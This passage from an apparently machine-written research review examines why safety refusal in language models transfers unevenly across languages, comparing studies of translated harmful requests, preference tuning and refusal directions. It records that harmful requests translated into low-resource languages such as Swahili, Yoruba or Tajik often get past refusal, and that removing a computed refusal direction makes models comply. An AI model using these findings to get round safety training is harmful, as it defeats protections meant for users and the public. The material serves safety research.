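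The toy model from the first section shows how this could happen. Safety training learns a direction *w* in the model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If pretraining taught the model so little Kamba that harmful and harmless requests produce nearly the same activity, no choice of *w* and *b* will separate them, however many Kamba examples the model trains on. Consistent with this, tuning the model on Kamba examples alone did not lower its harmful rate in Kamba, which went from 74 percent to 75 with supervised tuning and 78 with reinforcement learning.

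ChatGPT improved much more when Deng and colleagues trained it on 500 examples in ten languages, and its unsafe rate fell by more than half. Its better command of those languages could explain the difference.

A model that had read a lot of Hausa but learned it separately from English would also benefit from Hausa safety data. The experiment therefore supports a role for pretraining but does not show that refusal transfers between languages through shared representations.

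Results for Meta's chat model hint that safety training can transfer between languages. It gave harmful responses less often than the model tuned on translated data in all five low-resource languages, with rates of 44 and 73 percent respectively in Kamba. Shen and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered, so the data may have included some of these five, but it seems unlikely that Meta had much in Kamba. More thorough training, probably in other languages, apparently reduced harmful responses in Kamba more than weaker training in Kamba itself did.

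### The reward model's guesses

Reinforcement learning raised the harmful rate above that of the supervised model it started from, by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones. Shen and colleagues traced this to the reward model. It correctly told an ethical answer from a harmful one 63.3 percent of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in the low-resource ones, and guessing would be right half the time. Extra training with a method meant to make reward models more consistent raised these figures to 65.9 and 49.9 percent.

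In the low-resource languages, the model was therefore learning from a reward signal no better than chance. The researchers again blame pretraining, since they also built the reward model on Llama, which had seen little text in these languages. Poor translation would have the same effect. If translation by NLLB-1.3B removed the difference between good and bad answers, even a reward model pretrained on plenty of Igbo text could not have learned to tell them apart.

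The harmful rate also rose in the high-resource languages, where the reward model did better than chance. The results of this part of the experiment may therefore reflect a weak reward model more than an effect of language.

### Translation and the model's weak grasp

Having the same number of training examples in each language does not make them equally good. Shen and colleagues used machine translation for the training data, the test requests and the models' answers, and they acknowledge that it may have added noise to both rates. In their GPT-4 test, the harmful rate in Javanese was 34 percent. Deng and colleagues used requests translated by native speakers and found that about 13 percent of GPT-4's clear answers in Javanese were unsafe. The two studies also used different requests and grader instructions, so translation may account for only part of the difference.

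The grading instructions were also looser than the paper's definition of a harmful answer. The definition requires harmful content, but GPT-4 was instructed to label an answer harmful if it engaged with the request on topic. An answer that discussed a crime without helping anyone commit it could have counted as harmful.

A more serious difficulty is how few answers the harmful rate rests on. Even Meta's chat model gave an irrelevant answer to nearly two-thirds of the low-resource requests. Multiplying the two rates for each language and averaging gives the outcome for every 100 harmful requests:

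| Version of Llama 2 | Languages | Irrelevant | Harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | High-resource | 67 | 25 | 8 |
| Base model | Low-resource | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Supervised tuning | High-resource | 62 | 22 | 16 |
| Supervised tuning | Low-resource | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Meta's chat model | High-resource | 9 | 32 | 58 |
| Meta's chat model | Low-resource | 63 | 21 | 16 |

Counted this way, Meta's chat model gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, much as Vicuna did in Deng's study. It also refused low-resource requests far less often, because it seldom understood them. Failure to understand explains more of the gap for Llama 2 than for GPT-4, which gave a relevant answer to about three-quarters of low-resource requests.

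The following rate is a doubtful measure of understanding, at least for the base model, which scored 26 percent in English and 29 percent in Kamba even though it certainly knows English better. A base model tends to continue a text instead of answering it, so its irrelevant answers may reflect a lack of instruction training. The 33.0 and 24.8 percent in the first table are therefore weak support for the paper's claim that pretraining alone leaves a gap in relevance.

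Separate translation tests also suggest that Llama 2 has a poor command of small languages. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored the 7-billion-parameter base model's translations from English with COMET, an automatic measure that tracks human judgement fairly well. The model scored 76 for German and 44 for Icelandic. The paper did not test the five low-resource languages in the safety experiment, most of which probably have less text online than Icelandic.

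### Does more multilingual pretraining help?

If pretraining is the cause, a version of Llama 2 trained on more text in low-resource languages should refuse harmful requests in those languages more reliably after the same safety training. Shen and colleagues tried to test this by giving the same supervised safety tuning to Llama 2 and ALMA, a translation model that Xu and colleagues built by training Llama 2 further.

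| Model after supervised tuning | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| ALMA | 55.0 | 68.2 | 13.2 |

Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that adding low-resource text to pretraining helps "to a certain extent". But ALMA improved by exactly 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them did not change. The improvement may also be due to chance. Even if the researchers used all 520 AdvBench requests, only about 730 of Llama 2's low-resource answers were relevant enough to count. If those answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models is also about 2.4 points.

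A bigger flaw in the test is the set of languages ALMA learned. Xu and colleagues first trained it on up to 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. They then trained it on 58,000 human-translated sentence pairs. Some of these came from Flores-200, a translation benchmark covering about 200 languages, but all were in the same six languages.

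The version of ALMA that Shen and colleagues say they used had gone through only the first stage of extra training, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. So it had no extra training in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu, although they say ALMA's extra training included low-resource languages because it used Flores-200. The first stage covered six languages, and only two of them, English and Chinese, were among the ten in the safety test.

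The comparison therefore doesn't test the claim. An equal gain in both groups is roughly what one would expect if the extra text had slightly improved the model overall or had no effect. A small improvement in Hausa from training on Czech and Russian text would also fit the shared-representation explanation, but the results are too uncertain to support it.

A proper test of the pretraining explanation looks feasible with modest computing. The 7-billion-parameter model's COMET score for translation into Icelandic rose from 44 to 83 after training on the first billion tokens of extra text, about 80 million of them Icelandic, and on the human translations. The text stage took Xu and colleagues about 18 hours on 16 processors. Researchers could do the same with Hausa or Urdu text, add no text for a matched language, and then give the model identical safety training. If pretraining is the bottleneck,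 refusal should improve most in the languages with added text. This may not work for Kamba, which might not have enough text online.

### Other languages in "English" corpora

Developers often do not know which languages are in their models' training data. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language detector over six supposedly English corpora and found non-English text in all of them, ranging from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. Even when such text makes up less than 1 percent of a web corpus, it can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens.

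Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested older English models on more than 50 languages, using tasks such as labelling nouns and verbs. For the larger version of RoBERTa, labelling accuracy correlated at 0.67 with the amount of text in each language in its pretraining corpus, and at only about 0.3 with grammatical similarity to English. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and weakest for T5, which they attribute partly to vocabularies that replaced many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder.

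This weakens one argument for generalized values. A model that its developer describes as English-trained has probably read millions of French words in pretraining, so if it refuses a harmful request in French, that doesn't show it has extended its values to a language it never saw. The same doubt applies to the French story that InstructGPT wrote, which Ouyang and colleagues found exciting.

The study measured ability, though, and did not test refusal. Its measurements are also estimates, since the detector made mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 flagged lines from a corpus of stories, 55 were plain English. The obvious control would be to retrain a model on purely English text, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can filter a corpus that large well enough.

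### Refusal against measured pretraining text

Researchers could apply the same method to refusal by counting the text in each language in a public pretraining corpus, measuring the model's refusals in those languages, and checking whether the two rise together once safety data is held constant. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have done this. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of prompts that mix languages, lists uneven exposure in pretraining and in safety tuning as possible causes of its results. It notes that separating the two would require training information broken down by language and controlled comparisons of both stages.

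In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested several models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. The models included Olmo and Apertus, whose developers have openly documented their pretraining data, but the study did not relate the results to the amount of pretraining text in each language. The larger Olmo model complied with none of the original English requests and 13.7 percent of the translated ones. The largest Apertus model complied with 8.5 percent in English and 13.0 percent in translation. Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, complied more often in English (13.0 percent) than in translation (5.3 percent). These figures count irrelevant answers as safe, so a model can appear safe in a language it barely understands.

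Neuwinger and colleagues also trained smaller models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, followed by a second round of training on the models' own answers. The share of harmful requests that the models answered fell sharply:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before (%) | After (%) | Harmless requests refused, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 |
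| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

This result looks much better than what Shen's team got from Llama 2. The comparison is loose because the models were newer, the training set was large, and the test counted all answers. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that pretraining sets a fixed limit on what safety data can do. Part of Olmo's gain seems to come from refusing more requests of all kinds. Its refusal of harmless requests may be overstated, though, because human raters agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels. All three models also got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 84 to 68.5.

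Two other studies suggest that developers still need safety data in each language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama models of two sizes on different mixes of languages, and a balanced mix led to the fewest unsafe answers on its main test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety learned from high-resource data did not carry over reliably to other languages unless the training included examples in those languages.

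Neuwinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that languages missing from their training set improved nearly as much as those in it. Their models were trained on safety examples in 44 other languages, so a missing language may have had a close relative among them. The result does not show how much safety training in English alone would carry over to other languages.

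## Safety training in English only, tested in other languages

If a model trained on safety examples only in English then behaves better in Korean, Korean safety data cannot be the reason. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) tested this kind of transfer on toxic language, such as insults and threats. The transfer was strong, with English training alone making six models less toxic across 17 languages.

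They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model of the kind that did no better than chance in Shen's low-resource languages. Each training example holds a prompt, a preferred continuation and a rejected one. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model. For each continuation they compute *r*, the logarithm of how much more probable the model in training makes it than the frozen copy does. Training then minimises

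*loss = −log σ( β (r_preferred − r_rejected) )*

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training holds the model to its frozen copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected continuation to the preferred one. Once the gap is wide, widening it further gains little, so the model stops moving away from its starting point.

The training set had 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. To test the models, Li and colleagues had each one write 25 continuations for each of about 1,000 toxic prompts, mostly professional translations from English. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

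| Model | Before (%) | After English-only DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2 percent of their parameters. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were pretrained on relatively little non-English text, but the safety training still carried over to other languages. After the training, all six models wrote less natural text, according to an automatic measure. The larger BLOOM model's scores on multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese hardly changed.

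### How the English training reached other languages

Each layer of these models includes a feed-forward part, which consists of thousands of units called neurons. Every neuron has a key vector *k*, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector *v*, which it then adds to the model's activity. For incoming activity *h*, the layer's output is

*a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · h)*

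and *f* is a fixed function that stays close to zero unless *h* resembles the key. Each value vector makes certain next words more likely, so researchers can list the words that a neuron promotes.

Li and colleagues looked for neurons that contribute to toxic text in mGPT, a small multilingual model. They trained a simple classifier on English comments to find a direction for toxicity in the model's activity, then picked the 100 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it. The model has 196,608 neurons, and 36 of the 100 selected were active when it continued toxic English prompts. Although the search used only English, several of the value vectors promoted words with related meanings in a range of languages, and the neurons also became active on toxic prompts in many languages.

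When the researchers then manually lowered the activity of all 36 neurons, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale of 0 to 1. Raising the activity of just four of them made mGPT continue a neutral opening obscenely in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After DPO, the 36 neurons were less active in every language, which explains how English examples could reduce toxicity in Korean. A harmful habit trained in English could presumably spread to other languages in the same way.

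None of this requires the model to have acquired an aversion to harm. Earlier work on DPO, which Li and colleagues build on, found that models keep the ability to write toxic text and learn only to avoid activating the neurons that lead to it. A defender of the value-generalization explanation could reply that weakening a concept in every language at once is what a simple value would look like inside a network. It would be more useful to know whether the change also covers kinds of toxicity missing from the English examples. The test set included some prompts that speakers wrote to provoke insults specific to their culture, but the researchers did not analyse these separately.

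### Predicting transfer from translated sentences

Transfer varied by language, and in mGPT toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues suspected that these languages were less closely linked to English inside the model, and measured the link with bilingual sentence retrieval. They recorded the model's representations of 200 toxic prompts available in every language. For each Korean prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the closest representation. Retrieval succeeds if that prompt is the translation, and accuracy is the share of successes, averaged over the model's layers.

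In the toy model, retrieval succeeds when the shift *d* that translation causes is small compared with the distance between sentences of different meaning. The shared-representation explanation therefore predicts that English training should transfer best for languages where retrieval is most accurate. As predicted, retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² = 0.53). The researchers found similar results for Llama 2 and the larger BLOOM model.

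Together with the neuron interventions, this is the most direct evidence so far for the shared-representation explanation. The direct-coverage explanation cannot account for it, since all the training data was in English. The correlation alone would be weaker evidence, because the languages with the best retrieval, such as Spanish, Dutch and German, are also related to English and share its script, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025), which reduced toxicity by supervised tuning, also linked transfer to script similarity and share of pretraining text.

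### Avoiding toxic words and refusing requests

Avoiding toxic continuations transfers more easily across languages than refusal does. Toxicity depends mostly on word choice, so a model can improve by making toxic words less likely. To refuse, it has to recognise that a request, often a politely worded one, would lead to harm, and then decline. Clear instructions for a fraud might contain no toxic words. A model that wandered off topic or wrote nonsense would also do well on a toxicity test.

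Li and colleagues also could not test Zulu or Hmong, because Perspective API covers only high- and medium-resource languages. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests in Arabic and Hindi, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both are compatible with safety training transferring to languages with a fair amount of pretraining text but not to languages with less.

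This kind of transfer also extends beyond avoiding harm. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on people's preferences in one language and used them to tune models for summarization and dialogue in others. People preferred the tuned models to the untuned ones in up to about 70 percent of comparisons.

### Refusal trained in English and tested in twelve languages

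*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Aleksandra Krasnodębska, Wojciech Kusa and Aldo Lipani, applied the same training method to refusal. The researchers started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1 that others had altered by removing the refusal direction, and that answered most harmful requests. They retrained these models with DPO on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, using different sets of languages, and tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have much more text available than Zulu or Hmong.

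| Version | Training pairs | 8B: unsafe, high-resource (%) | 8B: unsafe, low-resource (%) | 70B: unsafe, high-resource (%) | 70B: unsafe, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | n/a | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Refusal removed | n/a | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Retrained in English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
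| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. In support of this, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8 percent of requests in Slovenian and 13.5 percent in Slovak after English-only training. But that training also removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. Some of the advantage of training in all twelve languages may come from the number of examples, because the mixed set was twelve times as large as the English one.

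The smaller model, by contrast, gave fewer unsafe answers in the low-resource languages after English-only training than after training on all twelve languages, and far fewer than Meta's own chat model. The paper states that the balanced mix was best for both model sizes, but its figures show this only for the 70B model.

The 8B model transferred refusal better than the 70B model, even though the 70B model knows these languages better. The smaller model may have learned to switch into English and refuse there. After English-only training, it replied in the user's language to only 47 percent of the low-resource requests, while the 70B model nearly always did. The researchers also report that enforcing replies in the user's language can make the smaller model less safe. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the ready-made models they tested, gave unsafe answers about 1 percent of the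 time and almost always refused with the same English sentence.

A refusal in English is still a refusal, and it means that the model detected something about the request. But the 8B model may simply have become more inclined to refuse, since every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, and the study didn't test whether the model refused harmless requests. On 50 ordinary writing tasks per language, the correctness score of the 8B model with English-only safety training fell from 2.1 to 1.1 on a scale of 1 to 5 in the low-resource languages, while its fluency score rose slightly. Refusals of ordinary tasks would produce scores like these, but replies in English might also explain them.

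### Related languages, and transfer from weak to strong

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. They report that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but their figures show that these two respond alike to training in other languages. After training in German, the unsafe rate was 2.9 percent in Polish and 2.6 percent in Czech. After training in Spanish, it was 6.0 percent in Polish and 7.6 percent in Czech. Shared representations predict this similarity for two languages whose sentences produce similar activity in the model.

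Safety training in Polish, however, left 5.6 percent of Czech answers unsafe, compared with 2.4 percent after training in English and 1.9 percent after training in French. How well the model knew the training language seems to have mattered more than how closely that language was related to Czech. Safety training in English transferred well to Czech here but poorly in mGPT, which had little Czech pretraining text, so transfer depends on how much the model was pretrained on a language as well as on how far that language is from English.

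The results of training in Latvian are hard for the value-generalization explanation to account for. The training cut unsafe answers from 54 to 8 percent in Latvian, but only from 75 to 35 percent in English, the language the model knows best. If the model had learned a general aversion to harm from the Latvian examples, poor comprehension could hardly explain why it didn't apply that aversion more fully in English. A supporter might reply that the model's Latvian was too poor for it to learn the aim, so it learned only a habit of refusing Latvian requests. That seems plausible, but it would mean that a model can refuse nine in ten requests in a language without having a general aim.

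### The same English examples in two models

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tested languages further from English. As a baseline for a model-merging method, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on about 2,000 English safety examples, without removing the models' existing refusals. The table shows the share of answers to the MultiJail requests that Google's Gemma 3 judged unsafe.

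| Test language | Llama 3.1, before (%) | Llama 3.1, after (%) | Qwen3, before (%) | Qwen3, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 0.6 | 21.9 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 37.8 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| Bengali | 42.8 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 31.5 |
| Telugu | 47.4 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Swahili | 55.9 | 33.4 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

The English examples made Llama safer in every language, but least so in Telugu and Swahili. They made Qwen3 safe in English but did almost nothing for Bengali, Telugu or Swahili. The data and test were the same, so the difference must lie in the models. Weaker links between English and these languages in Qwen3 would explain it, but Shin and Hwang did not measure them. The Swahili rates are also uncertain, because Gemma rated 55.9 percent of Llama's original Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge model rated only 14.7 percent unsafe.

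### Reading harm in a layer organised by meaning

In *LASA* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues argue that models understand requests in a form largely independent of language, but that ordinary safety training ties refusal to the language of its examples. They therefore tried to tie refusal directly to the meaning of requests.

They began by finding the layer where meaning matters most. They translated the same requests into several languages and recorded the model's activity at every layer. They then scored how well the activity formed groups, using

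*(b − a) / max(a, b)*

where *a* is a sentence's average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. They computed the score once with sentences grouped by language and once with translations of the same request grouped together. In the early and late layers, sentences clustered by language, and in the middle ones by meaning. The layer where meaning led by the widest margin was number 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

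Next, they trained a small classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using only the activity at that layer. When the classifier flags a request, the system inserts a written note saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. The researchers then tuned the model to answer with these notes in place. All the safety data was in English, Chinese and Korean.

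The result was compared with ordinary tuning on the same languages. The table shows one such method, KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The table lists rates of unsafe answers to MultiJail requests, averaged where a row covers several languages.

| Test languages | Llama 3.1 8B: original (%) | KTO (%) | LASA (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: original (%) | KTO (%) | LASA (%) |
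|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Korean (in training) | 21 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai | 13 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Javanese | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 | 27 | 11 | 5 |
| Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 | 56 | 57 | 13 |

Ordinary tuning was enough for the four better-resourced languages that had no safety data. LASA made a difference in Bengali and especially in Swahili, where ordinary tuning did not lower Qwen2.5's unsafe rate. On a second test, translated from an English set called HarmBench, LASA cut Qwen2.5's unsafe rate in Swahili from 86 to 25 percent, while KTO left it at 73. LASA's advantage was less consistent for Llama, whose unsafe rate in Bengali on that test was 17 percent with LASA and 15 percent with KTO. Most of the rates are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 requests per language, so differences of a few points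 mean little.

Neither main explanation easily accounts for the Swahili result. Qwen2.5's middle layer held enough information for a classifier trained on other languages to recognise most harmful Swahili requests, yet ordinary safety training had not led the model to refuse them. If the model had learned a general aversion to harm, it should have been able to make some use of that information. The result is also hard to square with the simple version of the shared-representation explanation, because Swahili was linked to English in the middle of the network and refusal still did not carry over. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary tuning depends on the late layers, where language dominates. When they trained the classifier on Llama's last layer instead, the average unsafe rate was 8.0 percent, against 2.8 percent at the chosen layer and 4.4 percent for KTO.

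The classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the Qwen2.5 models' Swahili exam scores, then levelled off. Both explanations predict this, since a model that understands a language better should have both closer links to English and a better chance of noticing harm. The researchers also tested requests partly written in emoji. LASA left 3 percent of answers unsafe when the emoji closely matched the original words, and 11 percent when the model had to infer the meaning. The method seems to work best by interpolation, when a new request is close in meaning to something the classifier has seen. However, one of the ordinary tuning methods kept the unsafe rate at 4 percent on the harder requests, so this may be a weakness of the classifier.

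Yang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests. Scores on general tests in several languages held up, so the models cannot have been refusing everything, but none of those tests consists of harmless requests that look harmful.

### Does a stronger shared representation raise refusal?

If refusal in a language is limited by how much its representations are shared with English, moving the model's activity in that language closer to its activity in English should raise refusal without new safety data. LASA does not test this, because it reads the shared layer and adds a classifier but does not make the layer more shared.

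*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) comes nearer to testing whether strengthening the general link between languages also strengthens refusal. It computes a small weight change that maps the model's activity on harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the pattern that leads to refusal in English, and it reports safety gains across languages. But because the change targets harmful requests and refusals, it is closer to installing refusal in each language than to strengthening the general link.

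Other evidence is less favourable. *MPO* (2025) trains a model to match, in each language, the margin by which it prefers safe to unsafe answers in its safest language. This made models safer than two methods that align representations across languages, though those methods may still have helped. Taking the margin from Arabic, Bengali or Swahili instead gave no effective improvement, much as training in Latvian did little for English.

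Improving a model's command of a language can reduce refusal. Shin and Hwang tuned models on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in one language at a time, with no safety examples. In Korean, the unsafe rate rose from 38 to 58 percent for Llama and from 11 to 45 percent for Qwen3. This does not refute the shared-representation explanation, because the tuning may have weakened existing refusals while improving the models' Korean. A test of that explanation would have to hold the original safety training constant, for example by aligning the languages before safety training begins.

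*Who Bridges Safety?* found high-resource safety data unreliable on its own, but with that data alone, only 1.16 percent of translated AdvBench requests succeeded against Gemma 2 9B, so adding other languages could have helped little there. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would be the added-text experiment suggested for Llama 2, with all the safety examples in English and retrieval accuracy measured before and after adding the text.

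## Refusal directions and neurons shared between languages

The toy model in the first section assumed that a single direction, *w*, governs refusal in every language. Researchers can check this in a trained model by estimating the direction from requests in one language and testing whether it controls refusal in another. These tests involve no further training, so they can show what languages share after safety training, but not how they came to share it.

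### Computing a refusal direction

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the main test on a dataset they call PolyRefuse. They took harmful English requests from AdvBench and two similar sets, and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. They then translated them all with Google Translate into 13 more languages, including German, Polish, Korean, Thai and Yoruba.

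For each language they recorded the model's activity, *h*, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded it at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed the whole request and before it begins to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

*r = (mean of h on harmful requests) − (mean of h on harmless requests)*

*u = r / |r|*

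Averaging cancels most of what varies from one request to the next, such as names and phrasing, and leaves what consistently separates the two groups. Each layer gives a different candidate direction, so the researchers kept the one that affected refusal most in a separate set of requests.

So far *u* is only a correlate of refusal. Harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in subject and tone, and *u* might track those differences without playing any part in refusal. To test for cause, researchers change the activity while the model is processing a request:

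*h′ = h + αu*

where α sets the strength of the push. The request and the model's weights stay the same, so if the model now refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, the added direction caused the refusal. In the toy model, adding *u* raises *w · h* by *α(w · u)*, which can produce a refusal only if *u* points at least partly the same way as *w*. Researchers also run the opposite test, in which they remove the direction and count how many refusals disappear.

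If adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse in Thai, its later layers can turn activity along that direction into a Thai refusal. The test doesn't show that a harmful Thai request would produce this activity on its own. Adding enough of the direction would presumably make the model refuse harmless requests too.

### Directions that work in other languages

Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" for a model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Nearly all of the 14 languages qualified, but Yoruba did not. The table gives results for five of them. A model "complied" with one of the 572 harmful requests if WildGuard, an automatic classifier, judged that it had not refused. The separation score is higher when harmful and harmless requests form more distinct groups in the model's activity. Yang and colleagues also used this score in *LASA*.

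| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: complied (%) | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B: complied (%) | Separation | Gemma 2 9B: complied (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

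When the researchers removed the English direction, compliance rose substantially in every language and model they tested. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, bringing compliance in the other safety-aligned languages close to or above 90 percent. Adding a direction lowered compliance. With the English direction added, Gemma complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages.

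Yoruba was the exception, because adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance only from 58 to 28 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to induce or remove refusal in a language where the model has no safety alignment. Their removal test supports a milder conclusion, because taking out the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 percent. Most of the refusals that Gemma did produce in Yoruba therefore depended on the same direction as its English ones.

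Wang and colleagues explain why refusal can still fail in translation when languages share a refusal direction. They found that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in other languages than in English. The harmful requests that got past refusal lay between the two groups. In the toy model, translation does not change *w*, but the shift *d* moves harmful requests back towards the threshold.

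Gemma's figures fit this well. Its separation scores hardly differ between English, German, Chinese and Thai, and it refused reliably in all four. Yoruba doesn't follow this pattern in the other two models. Llama's score is higher for Yoruba than for German, yet Llama complied with 83 percent of the Yoruba requests and 3.5 percent of the German ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group that still lies close to the harmless ones. That may be right, but it means the score is a poor guide to refusal. A better measure would be how far harmful requests in each language lie along *u*, compared with the point at which the model starts refusing.

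These results are also compatible with direct coverage. A developer who trained a model on German and Thai safety examples might well produce parallel directions, because the easiest way for the model to learn them would be to reuse its English direction. Llama's failures look somewhat uneven for a model that relies only on transfer. It complied with 25 percent of the Japanese requests and 29 percent of the Korean ones but only 10 percent of the Thai ones, although Japanese is in the highest Joshi class and Thai is two classes lower.

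Wang and colleagues caution that transfer may depend on how much pretraining text each language had, and that their findings may not hold for languages with extremely little.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova tested that possibility by adding three languages to PolyRefuse and repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger relative of one of the models above. Bashkir and Tajik are in Joshi class 1, below Yoruba and Belarusian.

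| Language | Complied (%) | Complied after adding the English direction (%) | Separation score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | n/a | 0.356 (0.345 to 0.377) |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 (0.155 to 0.195) |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | n/a | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 (0.045 to 0.061) |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 (0.061 to 0.082) |

Here the languages fall in almost the same order by separation score as by compliance rate, with only Bashkir and Tajik swapped. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation, although the Yoruba score is far below the 0.288 they found in the smaller Qwen2.5. Since both the model and the layer differ, it is unclear which score is more typical. The intervals reflect only the choice of requests, not translation errors.

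Ivanova counts any response other than a refusal as compliance, including irrelevant and garbled answers. In Belarusian the model complied with 24 percent of requests, but only 16 percent counted as successful attacks. The gap may be wider in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably knows less well. Ivanova did not measure how well the model handles ordinary requests in these languages, so the study can't show whether the model understood the requests it failed to refuse.

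Adding the English refusal direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. The partial effect indicates some link between Tajik and the model's refusal mechanism, since without one the added direction would have had no effect. Ivanova attributes the remaining compliance to weak alignment between these languages and English inside the model, probably because the model saw little text in them during training.

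Relatedness to a bigger language seems to have helped only sometimes. It seems to have helped with Belarusian, which is close to Russian, but the model almost never refused in Tajik, which is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi. Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Farsi in Arabic script, which may have kept the model from connecting them. Ivanova did not test Farsi, so this is a guess.

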